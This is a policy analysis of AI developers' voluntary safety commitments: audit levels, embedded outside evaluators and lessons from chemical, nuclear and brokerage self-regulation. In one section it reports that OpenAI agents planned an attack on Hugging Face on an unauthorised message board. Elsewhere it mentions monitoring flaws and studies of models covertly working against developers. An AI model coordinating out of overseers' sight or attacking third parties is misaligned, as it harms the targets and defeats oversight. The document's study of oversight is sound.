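Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used public evidence to check whether companies had kept the eight promises of 2023. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. They didn't count leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

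The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came bottom with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 at zero. (The paper's abstract gives the 17%. Its results section has 22.9%, which matches a score table that gives Palantir full marks, although the introduction lists Palantir among the 11 companies at zero.)

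A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. It doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Except in the promise on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish proof, and a company has reasonable grounds for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. Nvidia, for example, scored zero on protecting its weights, but it could have excellent security that it doesn't disclose or no security at all.

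A positive score can mislead too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, which helped lift the average for that promise to 92%. The scores are best read as a measure of how well each company documents its conduct.

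The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. These six were large developers with a public interest in safety before the Forum existed, and it admits only companies that show a strong commitment to safety. They were also six of the seven companies that signed on the first day, so the scores aren't enough to separate the effect of membership from whatever made a company sign early. Membership also earned some points directly, since the points for sharing information about risks went mostly to Forum members. To show that the Forum caused the difference, a study would need members' scores from before and after they joined, and scores from similar companies that stayed out.

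Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to people who draft commitments:

- Write precise promises that state the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.
- Aim each promise at particular companies or at a particular role in the supply chain, so that a company without models of its own doesn't promise to guard their weights.
- Build in public verification, for example a report six months after signing on what the company did for each promise.

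Requiring companies to fill in a line for every promise would probably do the most good for the least money, because they would have to produce evidence or leave a visible gap. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its voluntary commitments to its actions, and the researchers recommend it as a model.

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, is much easier to check. In December 2025 METR counted twelve frameworks among the twenty signatories. IBM and Samsung had published related documents, and 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that counted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as having no published framework and recommends that Mistral publish a full one. Nobody seems to have recounted the rest, so the best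 current figure is still twelve of twenty. It could be as high as sixteen if 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute have all published frameworks since. Either way, several companies were well over a year late.

The index covers nine companies and measures more than whether they kept their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports a C+ for Anthropic, a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a D+ for Meta, and an F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. On safety frameworks alone, the grades in the institute's summary run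 from B- to F.

Experts can consider things that a yes-or-no indicator misses, such as a promise that a company quietly weakened. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't redo the calculation or see how far the reviewers disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the criteria don't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The experts also marked companies down for things they hadn't promised to avoid, including military work. A buyer comparing suppliers might well want one grade that covers all of this, but someone checking a particular promise has to look at the evidence behind the grade.

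### Testing the models

A failed attack on a safeguard proves much less than a successful one, which shows that the safeguard can fail. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get around a safeguard and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, they would still see this result about 5% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. The test therefore cannot rule out a success rate of nearly 1%, and an attacker with a few weeks can make thousands of attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so this calculation understates the risk.

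Rival developers are well placed to do this work because they have the staff and computing power and don't depend on a fee from the company they test. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company had a reason to look hard for faults in a competitor's product, but also to be fair, because the other was about to publish too.

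Neither company was obliged to repeat the exercise, though, and rivals can fall out. Weeks before the results appeared, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its models over an alleged breach of its terms, but said that access for safety tests would continue. In a joint commitment, companies could agree to run such tests every year and settle who supplies the access. Rivals would still be poorly suited to reviewing each other's internal records, because those records contain the trade secrets that each would most like to have.

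For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the independent tester METR assessed the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and said in posts about the project that the companies could approve which confidential evidence became public but had no editorial control. The exercise showed that four competitors would accept the same outside assessment in the same month, and that the assessment could include models unavailable to the public.

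### What each depth of audit can prove

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence a reader can have in the result. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and many of his co-authors work for organisations that carry out evaluations.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
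|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper system access, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret systems; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
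| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

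The researchers say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible for now.

For safety frameworks, the important step is from level 1 to level 2, because level 2 is the first level at which anyone can check whether a company kept a promise to hold a model back. An auditor at level 1 can report that in three weeks of testing the model gave no serious help with cyberattacks, while an auditor at level 2 can repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure for a particular launch. A joint commitment that asks for "an audit" should therefore name the level, because a company could otherwise buy the cheapest one and still call it an audit.

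A level 2 audit is affordable for a leading developer but could be a serious expense for a small one. The small developer could start at level 1 and move up when its models cross a capability threshold.

### Choosing and instructing the auditor

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who finds too much may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with auditors who measured pollution at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the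 plants they audited cut their pollution.

AI developers could copy this fairly directly. They would pay a levy into a common fund, and an independent body would assign each of them an auditor from an approved list for a fixed term. A company could object to an auditor by showing a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues eventually want something similar. The money for audits at level 3 would come from a source other than the company. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards need government approval. Until then, they would require standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor.

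METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research* page. It still depends on companies for access, and a company annoyed by one report could invite a different evaluator next time. The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a chapter of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access any evaluator had announced.

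The evidence an auditor needs depends on the promise. To check a halting rule, it needs dated test results, the record of who approved the launch, and interviews with staff of its own choosing. It also needs an account of how the company used its computing power, because otherwise it can't tell whether the list of models is complete. Companies reasonably worry about leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

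The auditor also needs a standard to judge against. If the auditor uses only the company's own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. If the auditor uses only good practice elsewhere, a bad result doesn't show that the company broke its promises. The audit report should therefore judge separately whether the company did what it promised and whether that was enough. It could also list the clauses that nobody can check because they lack an actor, a trigger or a date, which would give the company a reason to rewrite them.

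Most of the recent disputes have been about publication. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full audit report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a version without the sensitive parts. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change, because an audit of one model may provide little information about a model released months later.

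### What the September pledges have delivered

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", and Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would "do the same", according to posts reproduced by ETV Bharat. Anthropic acted first. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report from October, says that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

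Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in that tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training,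 mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Comparing Anthropic's main team with the OpenAI team whose terms are best known shows the difference between the two companies most clearly.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Permanent, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls |
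| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Selected models, data and records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain their effect |

Anthropic has delivered most of what Amodei promised, though nobody can yet know whether the access is permanent. OpenAI has delivered a pilot, which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman announced. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's publisher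 has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI did this without anyone forcing it to, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. He also notices that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its duties under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. The Accord asks for less, so a company that measures itself against the Accord can truthfully claim success.

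The scope is also a problem for the Accord. As announced, OpenAI's four assessments deal with alignment and with safeguards during training and internal use. None is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its whole framework, including its thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI and the other signatories have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, and one of them could fill this gap by having its auditor check compliance with its whole framework.

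In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticizes Anthropic's arrangement, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades.

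Six people can't read everything, but they can make it risky for a company to hide things if they choose what to read. If they examine a random tenth of a company's safety decisions, and ten of those decisions broke the rules, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the company chooses the sample, the chance could be zero. Control over the sample matters more than the size of the team, and Anthropic's terms look considerably better than OpenAI's on that control.

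### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented outside review of an incident concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI agents had planned over several days on an unauthorised message board. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both non-profits, spent six days on OpenAI's premises trying to work out what the agents had done and why. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

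Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Without that statement, readers would have to wonder whether a gap in the report hid the main finding.

The investigation had severe limits. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave the investigators two days and then invited them back twice. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. The investigators also set out to understand how the models behaved, which is a narrower question than whether OpenAI's managers had followed the company's framework.

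METR later said that investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of the August report wanted investigators to have the access that the American transport safety board has after a crash, with a law to compel companies that refuse. A joint commitment could provide some of this access by defining in advance which incidents trigger an outside investigation and what the investigators may see. These terms would be harder to settle after an incident, when the company has strong reasons to negotiate hard and the investigators have very little time.

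### When the company edits or ends the check

Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since evaluators may work for several developers, and a detail about how a company trains its models can be both commercially valuable and relevant to the risk being evaluated. METR therefore keeps the work of its team embedded at Anthropic from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

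Secrecy can keep the public from knowing that information was withheld. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test an arrangement for embedded evaluations at OpenAI in July and August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

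Apollo Research has better terms, since OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But thezvi quotes a rule that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to attest. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, which would help readers somewhat, but they wouldn't learn what the engineer had said.

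A reviewer who has seen the full text can also judge the redactions. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. An audit contract could require such an assessment every time.

The last danger is that the company ends the arrangement. Apollo's pilot ends after four months, and OpenAI will decide whether to renew it after seeing what Apollo finds. Even a permanent arrangement is voluntary. A contract could make withdrawal more awkward by requiring 60 days' notice, with access continuing during that period. It could also give the evaluator the right to publish the date, the company's reason and a list of the questions still unanswered.

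## Why companies keep or break voluntary promises, and the record of other industries

A developer that keeps an expensive safeguard bears the cost with every release, while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. An auditor can establish whether the company kept its promise, but breaking it may still be profitable. A simple game with invented numbers shows why, and what would change that.

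### Two developers and one safeguard

Two rival developers have promised to keep a safeguard that slows down their releases. The table gives one company's profit per round, where a round could be one generation of models.

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps it | 10 | 4 |
| Company drops it | 13 | 6 |

A company earns more by dropping the safeguard whatever its rival does: 13 instead of 10 if the rival keeps it, and 6 instead of 4 if the rival drops it too. If the companies play only once, both drop it, even if neither is reckless, and each earns 6 instead of the 10 it would have earned if both had kept their word.

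A penalty can change the result if the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, is high enough. At an expected penalty of 3, a company that drops the safeguard while its rival keeps it earns 13 − 3 = 10, the same as if it had kept the safeguard, and any higher penalty makes keeping it strictly better. If outsiders detect only one breach in four, the fine has to be 12 to reach that level, more than the 10 an honest company earns in a round. At an expected penalty of 2.5, a company does better to keep the safeguard if its rival has dropped it (4 against 3.5) but to drop it if its rival has kept it (10.5 against 10), so the two can settle into a pattern in which one drops the safeguard and the other keeps it.

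Actual fines may be far below the required penalty. If one unit of profit in the game represents $100 million, the expected penalty must be at least $300 million, but California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

Most rivals meet more than once, though, and the fear of losing a rival's cooperation can do the work of a fine. Suppose that once either company detects cheating, cooperation ends for good and both earn 6 a round instead of 10. Let p be the chance of detection per round, and let δ be the discount factor, the value a company places today on one unit of profit in the next round. Cheating once brings in an extra 3 now. With probability p it also costs 4 in every later round, and those losses are worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today. Keeping the safeguard is therefore worthwhile if

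$$3 \le \frac{4p\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{3}{3+4p}$$

If detection is certain, a company will keep its promise as long as its discount factor is at least 0.43, which allows for a fairly impatient company. If the chance of detection is 25%, the discount factor has to be at least 0.75. Better monitoring therefore leads less patient companies to keep their promises, which is a reason to care about evaluators' access even when nobody can impose a fine.

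Companies have less reason to keep their promises in a race with one expected winner, because the discount factor also depends on whether there will be a next round. Suppose a company would value next round's profit at 95% of this round's, but sees a 30% chance that this round decides the race. Its discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, which is high enough to sustain the promise if detection is certain, but not if the chance of detection is 25%. The gain from breaking the promise may also be larger. If dropping the safeguard now is worth 33 instead of 13, because it might secure the whole market, the promise holds only with a discount factor of at least 0.85, even if detection is certain. A company that has lost the race also can't do much to punish the winner.

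The game also assumes that both companies earn more when both keep the safeguard than when both drop it. That is plausible if an accident would bring lawsuits and angry customers. But if the harm would fall mostly on strangers, both companies might be better off without the safeguard, and then repeating the game would not make them keep it.

### What the threat of a law is worth

Governments can give companies a reason to accept a cost by threatening a larger one. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a polluter that chooses between a voluntary agreement and the risk of legislation. If a law would cost the company $50 million and has a 40% chance of passing, refusing the agreement costs $20 million on average, so the company should accept any voluntary measure that costs up to that amount. If the chance of a law falls to 10%, that limit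 falls to $5 million.

In Segerson and Miceli's model of a single company, some agreement always suits both the company and the government, since a voluntary measure can be more flexible and cheaper to administer than a law. The company generally does more under the agreement when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the company may do as much as would be best for society, though the model doesn't guarantee it.

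Companies can also lobby to make a law less likely, and *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) includes this possibility in its model. In the example, lobbying that cuts the chance of a law from 40% to 20% saves the company $10 million in expected costs and halves what it would accept voluntarily. A developer that promotes its safety framework while lobbying against legislation is therefore weakening one of its own reasons to keep the framework. By the same logic, the November 2026 midterms, which made federal legislation more likely, should have increased what developers are willing to do voluntarily.

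When a voluntary agreement involves several companies, each can hope that the others will do enough, because a legislature usually judges an industry as a whole. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that has to meet a joint target or face a tax on emissions, and found that some companies still have an incentive to take part.

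Suppose six companies each face an expected cost of $20 million from a law, and the threat goes away if any four of them spend $15 million each. Once four have agreed, none of them wants to leave, because leaving would save $15 million but bring back an expected cost of $20 million. The other two pay nothing. This outcome is tolerable for pollution, where the total matters, but bad for AI if the two companies that stay out are the careless ones, since a single accident could do most of the harm. *Policing pollution*, the Criminology Research Council's study of the chemical industry in Australia, suggests that voluntary compliance by the majority may depend on somebody forcing the minority to comply.

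### Who joins

A voluntary programme that doesn't check its members can attract the companies with the most to hide, because they gain the most from looking like everybody else. Economists call this adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats it as one of three obstacles to self-regulation, along with free riding and moral hazard, which here means that members relax once they have joined. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four programmes run by American trade associations. The forestry programme, which expelled members that didn't comply, was better at avoiding adverse selection than programmes without real sanctions.

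Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash describe voluntary programmes as clubs whose members bear the cost of meeting a standard and in return share a good reputation that outsiders can't use. Suppose membership is worth 5 to any company, and meeting the standard costs a careful company 3 and a careless one 8. If the club checks that members meet the standard, only careful companies join, and customers can take membership as a sign that a company is careful. If it doesn't check, careless companies also join, at almost no cost. Customers eventually notice, the value of membership falls below 3, and the careful companies have no reason to stay.

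Potoski and Prakash (2005) found evidence that ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits, works. Among about 3,700 American facilities, those that joined complied better with government regulations. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* sets out four conditions that must hold before outsiders can learn anything from a company's membership: joining must be too burdensome for poor performers, good performers must still want to join, someone credible must check, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual companies. A joint commitment on AI that any developer can sign without changing anything does not meet the first condition.

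### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry suffered for it. "If another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt," a vice president of Dow Chemical recalled. In 1989 the industry's American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and other industries had copied it.

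The programme had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes specified practices but not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks share many of these features.

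King and Lenox could test the programme because federal law requires American factories to report their toxic emissions to a public register. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

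King and Lenox found adverse selection, meaning that companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, though this result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. After 1989 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They add that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were, which would explain part of the pattern.

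Such comparisons are difficult because companies chose whether to join, and perhaps those that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to cut. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, deals with this by looking at a company's other plants. If local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join, that also puts Dow's Louisiana plant in the programme, but it shouldn't directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes. This assumes that Dow doesn't transfer cleaner technology from one plant to the other. An early version of the paper found no reduction in pollution for a given size of plant, and in some calculations an increase of 7–9%. The version published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants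 outside the programme.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Another method gave 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates show fewer accidents.

A likely reason the programme cut accidents but not pollution is that a company bears much of the cost of its own accidents, while ordinary emissions mainly hurt its neighbours. Barnett and King looked at 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and estimated that an average one, which injured three or four employees, took about 1.4% off the responsible company's share price within five days. A death took off another 2.6%. Companies seem to have followed the advice that was in their own interest and neglected the rest.

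Barnett and King also measured how each accident damaged the share prices of other chemical companies, in a sample of 735. This damage increased after Bhopal and decreased after Responsible Care began. So the programme protected the industry, but not in the way its codes described. Members had opened their plants to thousands of tours, and the association had spent millions on advertising. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to act together, but they can protect it by influencing public opinion without fixing the problem.

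In 2005 the programme made outside certification compulsory, as many critics had asked. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The certifiers examined management systems, and a plant can manage these well and still pollute as much as before. The Gujarat auditors who helped to cut pollution had measured chimney emissions. An AI auditor who checks only procedures is more like the programme's certifiers.

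### Nuclear power: hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year the American utilities with nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its founding chairman explained the motive: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Barnett and King quote the remark from Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

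INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. The teams, which include engineers from other utilities, read the procedures and watch people work. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives see one another's grades at a private yearly meeting, and the utilities' joint insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that the company's top managers were part of the problem, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant was earning nothing.

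Emergency reactor shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit. His interviews and documents explain well how INPO worked, but they can't separate its effect from that of the NRC, which tightened its own rules in the same years. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that, in general, when nearly every company adopts a programme at once, almost none are left for comparison.

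King and Lenox note that INPO differed from Responsible Care in having fewer members, whose competition was limited by regulation, and in having behind it the NRC, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The lack of competition may matter as much as the threat of NRC action. A utility with a regional monopoly lost nothing by teaching another utility how to run a reactor, and it could often recover the cost of safety work from its customers.

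### Brokers: self-regulation that the law requires

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed AI standards body, is a private organisation, but the law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business. In 2021 it fined Robinhood, a share-trading app, $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million.

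The need for SEC oversight became clear in the 1990s, when FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, ran the Nasdaq market. Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994), examined prices for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the 100 they almost never used an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. Christie and Schultz suspected that the dealers were quietly colluding.

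The association had all of these prices and hadn't acted on them. Outsiders found the problem using public data. In 1996 the SEC, which the dealers didn't control, censured the association for failing to police them and made it promise to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

There is still a lot of misconduct in the industry, even with the SEC behind FINRA. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used FINRA's public records on individual advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. We can't tell from this how brokers would behave without FINRA, since there is no comparable group of unregulated brokers. But a public record of offences isn't enough to prevent misconduct when some firms are willing to hire the offenders.

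### Five conditions, and how AI developers measure up

Each feature that made these programmes more or less credible corresponds to a number in the game. Observable conduct raises the chance of detection, and a sanction corresponds to the fine. If one member's accident hurts everyone, the difference between 10 and 6 is larger. An outside authority makes both the sanction and the threat of a law believable. A few members can watch each other, and each knows its own cheating could end the arrangement. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly says that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or government, have impartial checks, and provide a forum for changing the rules.

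| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | FINRA | AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable conduct | Emissions, in a public register; the codes, only by self-assessment | Team visits and plant statistics | Trading records, inspections, public misconduct records | Published documents; outside evaluators at a few companies |
| Sanction | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, insurance costs, referral to the NRC | Fines and expulsion | None in the joint texts |
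| Shared loss | High after Bhopal | High after Three Mile Island | Moderate | Probably high after a disaster; rivals may gain from a smaller accident |
| Outside authority | None within the programme | The NRC, which can close a plant | The SEC | Government testers that can't block a release |
| Number of members | 130 to 160 | About 55 at first | Over 3,000 | Six in the White House Accord |

A programme doesn't need all five. FINRA has far too many members for them to monitor each other effectively, but compulsory membership and fines make up for that. INPO has weak formal sanctions but few members and a strong regulator. Responsible Care had little besides a shared loss, and it led to improvements mainly where members had their own reasons to make them.

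Voluntary promises are easier to keep in a small group, and this is the condition AI developers meet best. A handful of companies build the most capable models, employ one another's former staff, and study one another's products closely. But a group this small can't easily expel a member. A standards body without OpenAI or Google would lose much of its purpose, and both companies know this. The group also leaves out several companies that could catch up, including the leading Chinese developers.

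AI companies' conduct is much harder to observe than a chemical plant's. King and Lenox could show that the chemical industry was falling short because a law required every plant to publish figures in the same form, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nothing comparable exists for AI. A compulsory register of safety incidents, failed safeguards and skipped tests would let outsiders examine AI companies' conduct as Christie and Schultz examined share prices.

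Customers and insurers could penalize developers that break their commitments, even before any law does. A bank could refuse to buy from a developer that had missed an audit, and an insurer could charge that developer more. Neither would need to agree on anything with the developer's competitors. This works only for developers that need those customers or that insurance, and the difference in premiums would have to be significant compared with the profit from an early release.

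AI companies do share the losses from one another's accidents, but not reliably. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict laws for all of them. A smaller accident might instead send customers to a rival, whereas no utility could gain customers from Three Mile Island. INPO and Responsible Care both came after disasters, and Nash observes that trade associations impose codes in industries that the public already considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Waiting for a disaster or public distrust would be a poor plan for AI, because its first disaster might kill far more people than Bhopal did.

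The government institutes that test AI models are an outside authority, but they lack the NRC's power to close a plant. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have neither compulsory membership nor a regulator like the SEC overseeing it, so it would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA.

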